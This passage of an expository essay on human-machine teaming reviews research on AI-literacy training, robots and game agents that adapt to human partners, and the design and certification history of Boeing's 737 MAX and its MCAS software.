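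Licensing operators for one type of machine keeps their mental model matched to the equipment. In the United States, a pilot needs a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of large or jet-powered aircraft. The case of the Pan American copilot at Shannon shows why such rules exist and why they are limited, since a licence for the Constellation would not have removed his habits from the DC-4.

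Because skills fade, airlines also bring pilots back to the simulator regularly to fly emergencies in front of an examiner. These checks can reveal problems with the machine too. If many qualified pilots fail the same exercise, the airline should suspect the equipment or the course before it blames the pilots.

### Courses in using AI

Most people who use AI at work are not licensed or trained in a simulator. Their employers offer courses in AI literacy, which means understanding how AI systems produce their output, where they go wrong and how to judge the results. Some also teach prompting, or how to give a system clear instructions and enough context. One recent paper is titled *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). The evidence so far better supports the claim that human learning is understudied than the claim that it is promising.

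Courses can raise scores on tests of AI literacy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model averaged 55.2 on a literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group. They did not score reliably higher on items about recognising persuasion by AI or being influenced by it.

It is less clear that literacy improves the work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compared users on 20 measures, and the only significant difference was that those with higher AI literacy identified more of the appliances. The researchers suggest that literacy helps people act on an AI's answers more than it helps them write prompts. But if literacy had no effect, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 64% of the time.

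Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap who had Microsoft's Copilot. One group learned its features, and the other learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it context and refining its answers over several exchanges. The groups' documents did not differ significantly in average quality (18.1 out of 20 for the thought-partner group, 17.3 for the other). The thought-partner group got full marks on 77% of the documents it handed in, compared with 62% for the other group.

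That second result is fragile. The researchers chose the full-marks comparison after seeing how many documents had reached the top score, and 55% of the thought-partner group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the other group. Of the 194 people assigned to each group, 67 in the thought-partner group produced a full-mark document, compared with 76 in the other. The thought-partner group also worked in the afternoon, after a frustrating exercise in which pairs had to follow a fixed procedure for using Copilot together. Those pairs scored 10.7 out of 22, while pairs who could work as they liked scored 15.6. Many could not carry out the procedure, so their lower score is better evidence against that awkward procedure than against training.

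### Exercises with prototypes

Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, proposes that soldiers learn about AI systems as they learn about comrades, by working with them repeatedly until they can sense what each does well and badly. They may not be able to learn this in a classroom. Under his proposal, the US military would include prototypes in its exercises, with safeguards such as minimum distances between soldiers and robotic vehicles. He warns that if the military waits for mature systems, soldiers may have to learn under enemy fire.

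Ryseff, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, prefers this to building AI that explains its reasoning. He notes that in repeated experiments, explanations made people defer to the AI more without making the team more accurate. He argues that people who can work out the right answer don't need an explanation, and that others will take it as a sign of rigour. This overlooks people who can check an answer more easily than find it. A soldier might take hours to plot a safe route from fifty reports of mines, but only minutes to check a proposed route against the reports that the machine cites.

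Repeated exercises will build a sound mental model if soldiers find out soon afterwards whether the machine was right, and if the machine they later use behaves like the one they trained with. Exercises can meet the first condition because the organisers know where the targets were. The second is harder to meet, because developers improve a prototype by changing its behaviour, so a soldier's instincts may fit an earlier version. Safety limits also keep soldiers from seeing how the machine behaves in the most dangerous manoeuvres. Besides training operators, Ryseff wants developers to train AI on the cases that people miss, such as hidden bombs that show up only when a system combines several sensors.

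### What makes a good partner for a machine

If some people work better with machines than others do, employers can select them or teach their habits to everyone else. Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, propose to "engineer" the humans in this way. They argue that making machines behave like people would waste what machines do better, so people have to stop expecting human behaviour. They compare this adjustment to working with colleagues from another culture, and list useful qualities drawn from research on human teams.

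| How to obtain the quality | Qualities proposed by Dubrow and Orvis |
|---|---|
| Selection | Agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience |
| Selection or training | Seeing things from another's point of view, adaptability, tolerance for ambiguity, cognitive flexibility, readiness to trust |
| Training | Knowing which teammate does what and when, clarity about roles, agreed ways of communicating |

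Dubrow and Orvis present these as hypotheses still to be tested, and some look risky. They recommend agreeable people partly because such people may accept an AI's suggestions without fully understanding them, but automation bias begins in much the same way. Whether readiness to trust helps or harms an operator depends on how reliable the machine is.

In *There's no "I" in HAT* (human-agent teaming), Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. They also think the skills an operator needs depend on how much responsibility the machine has and how complex the team is. Someone whose assistant can unlock the front door needs to understand that assistant better than someone whose assistant only formats documents. Calibrated trust depends on the particular machine, so recruiters cannot test applicants for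 it, and operators have to acquire it through training or experience.

The best evidence that working with AI is a separate skill comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others with one of two chatbots. Ability alone and ability with AI correlated at only 0.34, so one accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Among people who answered six questions alone instead of three, which gave a more precise measure, the correlation was 0.64, or about 41% of the variation. The two abilities therefore overlap more than the 0.34 correlation suggests, but much of the skill of working with AI still seems to be distinct.

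Riedl and Weidmann found that people whose prompts took account of what the chatbot knew and needed to be told did better when working with it, but not reliably better when working alone. The same person also got better replies on questions where she did this more. This suggests a habit that people could learn, although they did not try to teach it. They inferred the habit from the prompts, so they may partly have measured good prompting.

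The comparison of the two chatbots also gives some support to the advocates of training. One chatbot was 32 percentage points more accurate than the other when each worked alone, but only about six points more accurate when each worked with a person. For these users, switching to the stronger chatbot improved the team much less than the difference in solo accuracy would suggest. Both chatbots date from 2024, and current systems would make far fewer errors for people to correct on questions of this kind.

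### What training can do about attention

No course will enable an operator to watch a quiet screen attentively for eight hours, but advocates of training claim only that people can learn to use their limited attention more effectively. Engelbart said that he was not trying to increase anyone's native intelligence, only to organise it better. He gave the example of a finger, whose reach is fixed by the joints and tendons but whose strength, speed and coordination improve with practice.

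An operator with six displays that each take ten seconds to read can learn to check them in a fixed order, and so read each one once a minute. An untrained operator who looks wherever something moves may leave a frozen display unread for much longer. Practice also makes routine actions nearly automatic, which leaves more attention for anything unusual.

These gains are limited. Checking six displays in order is a repetitive task, so the half-hour limit on attention still applies, and selecting more conscientious people will not remove it. Training helps more once the operator knows that something is wrong, because someone who has practised handling a fault many times can recognise it sooner and respond correctly. It helps least when the machine is wrong and raises no alarm, as in Patriot's attacks on friendly forces.

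## The case for letting both adapt

Some researchers think that operators and machines both change, although a designer who improves a display expects operators to stay much as they are, and an instructor who runs a simulator course expects the same of the machine. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods treat the person and the machine as one unit, which they call a joint cognitive system. They use "cognitive" to mean that the system can use experience to change its behaviour and so keep control of its task. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* describes the central idea as co-agency, meaning that person and machine act together. On this view, a new display changes how operators work, which in turn changes what they need from the display.

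Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, observed unplanned adaptation on both sides after anaesthetists began using a new computerised system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. They followed 22 operations and found that the system created extra work, much of it at the busiest moments. The anaesthetists responded by changing both the system ("system tailoring") and their own behaviour ("task tailoring"). For example, an anaesthetist might rearrange a screen before the operation and learn to finish a fiddly step before the surgeon needs her attention.

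The study is good evidence that people adapt whether or not a manager asks them to, but weaker evidence that they should have to. These anaesthetists were coping with a clumsy machine, and a better one would have needed less tailoring. The machine changed only because people changed it. Since then, researchers have built robots and software agents that adjust to their partners by themselves, and have tried to plan how people and machines will both change.

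### Swapping roles

Human teams sometimes cross-train, which means that members take turns at each other's jobs to learn what their colleagues need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, turned this into a procedure for a person and a robot. The robot keeps two sets of numbers. One records how likely the person is to do each thing next in a given situation, and the other records how desirable each of the robot's own actions is. From these it calculates a policy, or what to do in every situation. Training then repeats four steps:

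1. Each partner does its own job, while the robot counts what the person does and updates its predictions.
2. They swap. The person does the robot's job, and the robot plays the person, choosing moves according to its predictions.
3. The robot adds a fixed bonus to the value of every action that the person chose in the robot's role.
4. The robot recalculates its policy.

Nikolaidis and Shah tested the method on 36 people recruited from MIT, who placed screws in three positions for a robot to drill. Some wanted to place all the screws first, and others wanted the robot to drill each one straight away. The researchers asked each person's preference and deliberately started the robot with a different plan. One group cross-trained with the robot in a virtual workshop. The other used a standard form of reinforcement learning, rating each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Both groups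 then did the task beside a real industrial robot.

| Measure | Cross-training | Rating the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's learned actions that matched the person's wishes | 96% | 75% |
| Time with both in motion | 5.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Agreement that the robot was trustworthy, out of 5 | 4.05 | 3.00 |

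The three timings come from the 20 participants who wanted to place one screw while the robot drilled the previous one. Cross-trained participants waited 29% less than the others, which is equivalent to the paper's figure of 41% more waiting for the other group. Nikolaidis and Shah did not compare the groups' completion times, because these depended mostly on each person's preferred order.

Swapping roles may not account for all of the improvement. A person who takes over the drill shows the robot which action she wants, whereas if she only rates an action as bad, the robot still has to guess which other one would be good. A fairer test would have let the second group demonstrate the drilling too, without having the robot take the person's role.

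It is also unclear how much the people adapted. Eight of the 36 switched their preferred order during training, but the procedure mainly teaches the robot to do what its partner prefers, even when that method is inferior.

### Deciding when to lead and when to follow

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) classed cross-training as one-way adaptation for this reason. They wanted a robot that would steer its partner towards a better method if the partner was willing, and give way if not. To do this, the robot has to estimate how willing the partner is.

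In one example, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. HERB can either face the door or have its back to it. Facing the door works better because HERB's sensor points forward, but a person who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer the other position. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it does not move.

The researchers describe a partner by a single number, her adaptability α, which is the probability that she will switch to the robot's strategy at the next step. It ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who always does. The researchers call this the bounded-memory adaptation model because it assumes that people react only to the last few steps, three in the main experiment.

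HERB starts by assigning equal probability to five possible values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). If the person refuses to switch, HERB multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, which is the chance that such a person would refuse, leaving aside a small allowance for random moves. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The five probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. HERB compares the benefit of goal A, and the chance that the person will switch, with the time lost by holding out. When the expected benefit no longer justifies the delay, HERB helps the person reach goal B.

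The researchers tested this online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. To encourage people to choose goal B first, they started the table at an angle that made B look closer, and they kept only those who chose it. Of those paired with the adaptive robot, 57% ended up at goal A, compared with 26% of those whose robot had cross-trained with them. A third robot was set to pursue only goal A. Everyone paired with it complied because there was no other way to finish, but they rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive robot.

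This result is a modest success for leading people gently. The approach depends on the robot correctly identifying the better goal, which HERB did because its programmers had specified it. In a follow-up with 43 people, those who initially trusted the robot more and themselves less were more likely to follow it. They would presumably also follow a robot that had identified the wrong goal, which would look much like automation bias.

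### Learning to cook with strangers

Researchers who build game-playing agents came to the problem from another direction. Many of their best programs had learned by self-play, in which an agent plays an enormous number of games with copies of itself. Self-play produced expert players of Go and other competitive games that had never played with a human in training.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained why this success might not extend to cooperation. An agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does even better when the opponent blunders. In one of their examples, it expects 3 points and gets 7. But an agent that relies on a perfect partner may choose a plan worth 8 points if the partner plays well, and get only 1 because the partner does something else.

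The researchers tested the idea with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens with different difficulties, such as a narrow space where the cooks collide, or a counter that divides them so that neither can make soup alone.

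They first recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to make a program that imitated human play, and trained an agent to cook with it. They used the other half to make a second imitation as the test partner. The self-play agents did extremely well with themselves and much worse with this simulated person. The agent trained with the first imitation did considerably better. The pattern was the same with real people in most kitchens, though weaker.

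Practising with the human model helped the agent even though the model predicted the real participants much less accurately than it predicted the simulated one. Carroll and colleagues thought the benefit came from the agent's adapting to the person's actions. If the agent predicts that its partner will fetch an onion but she reaches for a plate, it needs to change its own plan.

Later work gave reasons to be cautious about simulated people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by imitation models with the original human recordings, measuring how much of the cooking and serving each player did. The models covered only part of the range of human behaviour, so an agent could do well with them and still fail with a person who, for example, leaves all the serving to her partner.

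*Overcooked* has also become a rather narrow test. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used the game to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and that almost all of them vary the partner but not the kitchen. When Zhang and colleagues put five kinds of agent that had each trained in a single kitchen into 100 new ones, the agents failed. Their own agent trained in many kitchens with many different partners, and also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do.

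In one study, 73 people played a short game with an AI agent and with five rival agents, in two kitchens that the first agent had never seen. It scored higher than all five rivals, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. Yet its training partners were frozen, meaning they did not learn from playing with it. Practising with a wide variety of partners can evidently produce an agent that people experience as adaptive, even if none of those partners adapts.

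### Training against partners who adapt

Real partners change, and an agent that treats them as fixed may misread them. One remedy is to let two agents learn together, but they tend to develop habits that only they understand. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the card game Hanabi this way and came to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

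In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefits of an adaptive partner without the private code. They train agents in levels and freeze each level before training the next. Their version of *Overcooked* has three salads, each with two ingredients. Each cook can supply one of the two, so the cooks have to settle on the same salad without talking.

Level-0 agents are simple, hand-written programs that each play in a fixed way and ignore their partner. A level-1 agent practises with several of them without being told which one it is playing with. It learns to wait until the other cook shows which salad it is making, and then to help. In 85.5% of games, the level-1 agent was the second to commit to a salad.

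A level-2 agent then practises with a set of frozen level-1 agents. If both cooks wait, nobody makes a salad, so the level-2 agent learns to choose first, much as a person might on seeing that their partner is waiting for them. It chose first in 79.6% of games with new level-1 partners, and in 84% of those games the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad.

Biswas and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training cannot create a private signalling convention, which they define as an arbitrary code that fails with every partner who does not share it. The hand-written agents use no such code and cannot learn one, because they are frozen. A level-1 agent that plays as well as possible with all of them therefore cannot depend on a code, and the same reasoning applies to level 2. One of the assumptions is that each agent learns the best possible response to every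 partner one level below. Actual training probably falls short of that, since level-1 agents still failed with level-0 partners in about one in eight of the games where someone put an ingredient on the plate.

The experiments still support the general idea. Agents that had learned together succeeded in 100% of games with their own training partners but only 18.75% with strangers. The drop was between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points for agents with nested training. The researchers also gave nested training to five existing agent designs. All five did better with new adaptive partners, and the largest improvement was from 35% to 92%.

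A harder version of the game limited some partners to certain recipes, which the level-2 agent had to discover. It learned to pick up one ingredient and watch its partner. Partners reacted after a median of 12 steps if they could use the ingredient and 29 if they could not. The agent's first choice was usually suitable. When it was not, the agent switched in 61% of games, but only 21% of those games then succeeded.

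To test NestRL with people, Biswas and colleagues recruited 25 participants online. After some practice, each played ten 40-second games with the NestRL agent and ten with PACE, an existing agent that tries to identify its partner and adapt. Teams with NestRL delivered the salad in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE. On a seven-point scale, participants rated NestRL's adaptiveness at 4.42 and PACE's at 2.56. They also felt less hurried with NestRL.

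The difference is large, but it does not show the effect of nested training alone, because PACE differed from NestRL in design as well as training. PACE had been trained only with fixed partners. In simulation, nested training raised PACE's success rate with adaptive partners from 56% to 83%, about the same as NestRL's, but people never played with that version.

Success also rose over the five games of each round with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE. Biswas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was adapting to the person. The person may equally have been learning to follow an agent that commits to a choice early. All three salads were worth the same, so the person lost nothing by following it. In a task where the choices differ in value, an agent that reliably moves first is useful only if it tends to choose well.

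### How rare mutual adaptation is

Few researchers have observed adaptation in both directions. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and recorded who adapted to whom.

| Who adapted | Number of works |
|---|---|
| The AI adapted to people | 8 |
| People adapted to the AI | 12 |
| Each adapted to the other | 7 |
| Neither adapted | 23 |

Only 11 of the 50 studies covered more than a single episode of work. People's habits and skills take longer than that to change, so most of the studies were too short to show much mutual adaptation, even if it would eventually have occurred.

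An earlier review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), seems to contradict this by putting the share of studies with two-way adaptation at 84%. But Kumar, Chen and Wang searched for terms such as "mutual adaptation" and made two-way learning a condition for inclusion. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover as many techniques as possible, and included datasets and tools in which nobody would expect a person to adapt. Neither figure shows how common mutual adaptation is in the field as a whole.

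Kumar and colleagues also found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Many of the studies they list are small, and several had ten participants or fewer, including a marble-maze study with two.

### When both partners keep moving

In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa found that HERB and its partners sometimes kept switching to each other's strategies, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. This happened in 23% of the samples. That version of the robot assumed that people remember only the previous step. When a person tried the robot's strategy and then returned to her own just after HERB had switched to hers, the robot wrongly inferred that she was willing to adapt. Extending the assumed memory to three steps described people's behaviour better, but a much longer memory would make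 the robot slow to detect a real change of mind.

People also change their behavior when they expect a machine to adapt to them. In the follow-up with 43 people, those who had held out for goal B came to trust HERB more after it gave way. The researchers had hoped that this trust would make them more flexible, but only 13% of them switched the next time. Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass HERB in a corridor, and 79% of those who had refused to adapt in the first task refused again in the second. One participant stood firm in the belief that HERB "would eventually figure it out."

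That is a sensible response to a robot that adapts to its users, and it does little harm when the task involves only a table. In more dangerous work, operators whose machine adapts to them could come to believe that they don't need to learn its limits. They would then be less prepared when it could not adapt.

A pair that does settle down may settle on habits that nobody else shares. In an extreme case, some co-trained agents in the NestRL study failed together even when both had learned to make the same salad. Human partners would probably be more flexible, but workplaces where people cover for each other face the same problem. If a monitoring system has spent a year adjusting to one nurse, the colleague who takes over during an emergency gets a machine adjusted to someone else. Aviation uses standard controls and a separate licence for each type of aircraft partly to prevent such surprises.

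People can also become too much like the machine. Moghaddam and Alipour report evidence that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the separate knowledge that made a person useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the person shared only 30 of the machine's 150 errors, so the best possible team score was 97%. If she gradually comes to share 90 of them, the best possible score falls to 91%, however smoothly the two work together.

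A machine that weighs its partner's views is not always better than one that simply accepts them. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) had 69 people invent names for objects with a computer agent. The person and the agent each had only part of the information about every object. In one version, the agent's chance of accepting a proposed name depended on how well the name fitted its own observations. If the new name fitted half as well as the current one, the agent accepted it half the time. Pairs using this rule arrived at names that reflected both partners' information better than an agent learning alone did. But there was no significant difference between that agent and one that accepted every proposal. With so few people divided among three versions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate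 benefit.

### From kitchens to cockpits

*Overcooked* suits mutual adaptation unusually well. A game lasts less than a minute, both cooks want the same thing, and a failure wastes only one salad. Players also see at once whether the dish reached the counter. By contrast, a radiologist may wait months to learn whether she was right to overrule a program, and a missile crew may never find out what an object on the screen would have done.

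These studies also average scores over ordinary games. Biswas and colleagues observed 250 games between people and each agent, far too few to reveal a rare disaster. Even a much larger trial would reassure a safety regulator only about the machine as it was during the trial. A developer can check that a new version is a compatible update before releasing it, but a system that keeps learning in use may change after every check.

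Moghaddam and Alipour found that the works they reviewed rarely specify how to validate, deploy or reverse such changes. They sketch a remedy for a factory aisle shared by robots and workers. A robot's distance from a person follows a rule that an auditor can read, which adds a fixed margin to an allowance for the robot's uncertainty about where the person will go. The robot may learn to keep further away from a technician who cuts corners. It can also learn when to explain itself or ask whether "wait" was meant for it, since mistakes about those do little harm. Engineers test each new policy alongside the old one before switching over, and can switch back.

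Operators still need to follow what the robot is doing as it learns. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) argues that users of any cooperative machine must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and must be able to redirect it easily. Adaptation makes the first requirement harder to meet, because what the machine did last month is a poorer guide to what it will do today. The factory design tries to compensate by having the robot project its intended path on the floor. The aisle is only an illustration so far, and finding out whether workers keep looking at the projections would take months of observation in a real one.

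## Whether design can protect pilots: Airbus, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Airline pilots are among the most carefully selected and trained operators of any machine, yet they occasionally stall an aircraft that can still fly. Designers can build aircraft that resist the pilot's worst mistakes. Airbus and Boeing, which build nearly all the large passenger jets flown in the West, have both done this, but they disagree about whether the pilot should be able to override these protections. Their aircraft give some idea of whether good design makes safety depend less on the operator.

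### Hard and soft limits

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which it is designed to fly safely. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Raising the nose increases this angle and, up to a point, the lift. Beyond that point, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, meaning it loses lift and begins to fall. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but may feel the aircraft sinking and be tempted to raise it.

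Envelope protection is automation that helps keep the aircraft within these boundaries. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, a pilot can pull the control stick all the way back and the computers will raise the nose only as far as the limit allows. Boeing uses soft limits. *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation* (Brennan and Li, 2017) explains that the controls resist more strongly as the aircraft nears the edge of the envelope, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go past it.

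Both approaches fit the machine to the pilot, but Airbus is more concerned that a frightened pilot will pull too hard, while Boeing is more concerned that the designer will fail to foresee an emergency in which pulling harder is right. If an aircraft is about to hit a mountain, an Airbus pilot can pull fully back and get a steep climb without judging where the limit is. A Boeing pilot has to judge the limit by feel, but can exceed it and risk damaging the aircraft if nothing less will clear the ridge.

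The best choice depends on how often each kind of emergency occurs. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies, pilots with no protection would leave the envelope by mistake 50 times and for a good reason twice. A hard limit prevents all 50 mistakes but also blocks the two justified manoeuvres. If a soft limit's resistance stops nine mistakes in ten, it prevents 45 of the mistakes and still allows both justified manoeuvres. On these figures the two designs differ by three cases in 1,000, and both are far better than no protection.

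The companies' stated principles are also closer than their reputations suggest. Kahn and colleagues reproduce a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in which Airbus says that automation must not work against the pilot within the normal flight envelope unless safety absolutely requires it. Boeing calls the pilot the final authority, but also wants systems that tolerate errors. Pilots' opinions do little to show which approach is better. Brennan and Li cite one study in which pilots tended to prefer whichever make they flew, and another in which only Airbus pilots favoured hard limits.

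### Making a new 737 feel like the old one

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to fit its pilots' existing habits. The fullest account of the aircraft's origins is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after two MAX aircraft crashed. In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 NG. The 737 sits so low that the new engines would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

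This changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The nose tended to rise further, and in one test manoeuvre the control column felt lighter as pilots pulled it back, although the regulations require a smooth response. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, says MCAS was meant to mimic the column forces and pitching behaviour of the 737 NG.

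MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust this surface, which they call trimming, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. As Boeing first delivered it, the software followed these steps:

1. It became active when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported an angle of attack above a set threshold.
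2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds at a time in the accidents.
3. When the reported angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. If the pilot used the electric trim switches, it stopped, but it acted again five seconds later if the reported angle was still too high.

If the angle of attack really was too high, lowering the nose would reduce it and MCAS would stop. But if the sensor was faulty, its reading could stay high whatever the aircraft did, and MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly.

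The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. By comparing both readings, the software could have detected that a sensor was wrong, though not which one. That would have been reason enough to switch MCAS off, since the aircraft needed it only in unusual manoeuvres. According to the House committee, Boeing employees questioned the reliance on one sensor in 2015 and the repeated activation in 2016, but their colleagues did not investigate thoroughly. The chief project engineer approved the design without knowing about either feature.

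Boeing had also intended every MAX to have an alert that lit up when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, so more than 80% of the fleet, including both aircraft that crashed, had no working alert. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, decided not to fix it until 2020, and did not tell the airlines. Boeing and the FAA both judged that the alert was not critical to safety. It would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have pointed the crews towards the cause of the problem.

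The MAX also differed from the older 737 in how a switch at the base of the control column, under the cockpit floor, worked. If the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, the pilot can pull back on the column, and this switch cuts out the trim motor. MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. Barshi and colleagues point out that the aircraft would therefore seem unpredictable to the pilot. When she pulled back, the same movement of the nose might stop or continue, depending on which system was causing it, and she could not see which. The MAX felt like the older 737 while MCAS worked properly, but behaved differently when it failed.

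### Avoiding the simulator

Airlines wanted pilots to be able to switch from the 737 NG to the MAX without training in a simulator. Boeing made this a goal from the start, and its chief project engineer told the House committee that it was a "design objective." In a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to pay $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the two models interchangeably. It also agreed to pay for training beyond 10 hours if the FAA required more than that, or required a simulator.

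The committee estimates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. That seems to be the upper end of the range, since it appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy, along with the 34 already delivered and 246 firm orders. Without the options, the penalty would have been $280 million. The estimate also assumes that pilots who needed a simulator session would count as unable to fly the two models interchangeably, which is not clear from the contract's terms as the committee reports them.

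Airlines also had a practical reason to avoid the requirement. In January 2020, Southwest had nearly 10,000 pilots and three MAX simulators. If each pair of pilots needed one four-hour session and every simulator ran for 20 hours a day, training them all would have taken about 11 months.

The goal affected both the aircraft and what Boeing said about it. According to an email summarising a 2013 meeting where employees discussed MCAS, there might be "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function. Boeing described MCAS as an extension of an existing trim system. According to the committee, Boeing also left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, which would have given pilots a further check on their speed, partly because it might have led to simulator training.

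On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft. Within hours, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee found no evidence showing whether he knew about the redesign. The FAA officials who decided on training learned of the redesign only after the first crash. In August 2016 they approved a course that didn't use a simulator, and the FAA later estimated that it would take about two hours on a computer. Boeing maintains that it did not hide MCAS, and that it repeatedly told regulators and customers about it by name.

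Boeing's managers told the committee that making the two models alike was a safety measure, because a pilot might fly both on the same day and should not have to remember which one she was in. This is a serious argument, as the Pan American copilot at Shannon showed when he pulled the wrong lever because his new aircraft differed from his old one. But it supports making the controls and handling alike, not omitting from the manual a system that could move the tail by itself.

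A simulator course might not have prevented the crashes either, since it would have helped only if someone had recognised the MCAS hazard and included it. In 2015 FAA staff listed six systems on the MAX that might need simulator training, and MCAS was not among them. If Boeing and the FAA had built a course around that list, pilots might have spent hours in the simulator without ever seeing MCAS fail.

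### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing considered that MCAS might act when it should not. It classified this as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to deal with it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of the assumptions behind this classification. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls. They would not need exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately retrim to relieve the force on the column. They would also follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim motor with two cutout switches.

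These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might trigger MCAS, so the pilots in the test had one problem to solve. A faulty sensor would also activate the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and cause alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

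Three crews then faced the whole combination.

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October 2018 | Trimmed against MCAS several times, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times, but did not use the cutout switches | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Trimmed against MCAS, used the cutout switches, then apparently turned electric trim back on | Crashed, killing 157 people |

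The NTSB found that the three crews all responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely had help from a third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat, who recognised what was happening and told the others what to do. The captain afterwards reported several alerts to the maintenance staff but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the next day's crew did not know what had worked.

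Barshi and colleagues reconstruct the second flight from the pilots' point of view. The stick shaker started as the aircraft was leaving the ground, too late to stop safely on the runway and too low to recover from a stall. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond and then had trouble finding the checklist. The crew raised the flaps, as they would on any normal flight, which allowed MCAS to act. For about six minutes the captain kept trimming the nose back up, on average at least once every 18 seconds, but never told the first officer. He then handed over the controls. The first officer did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

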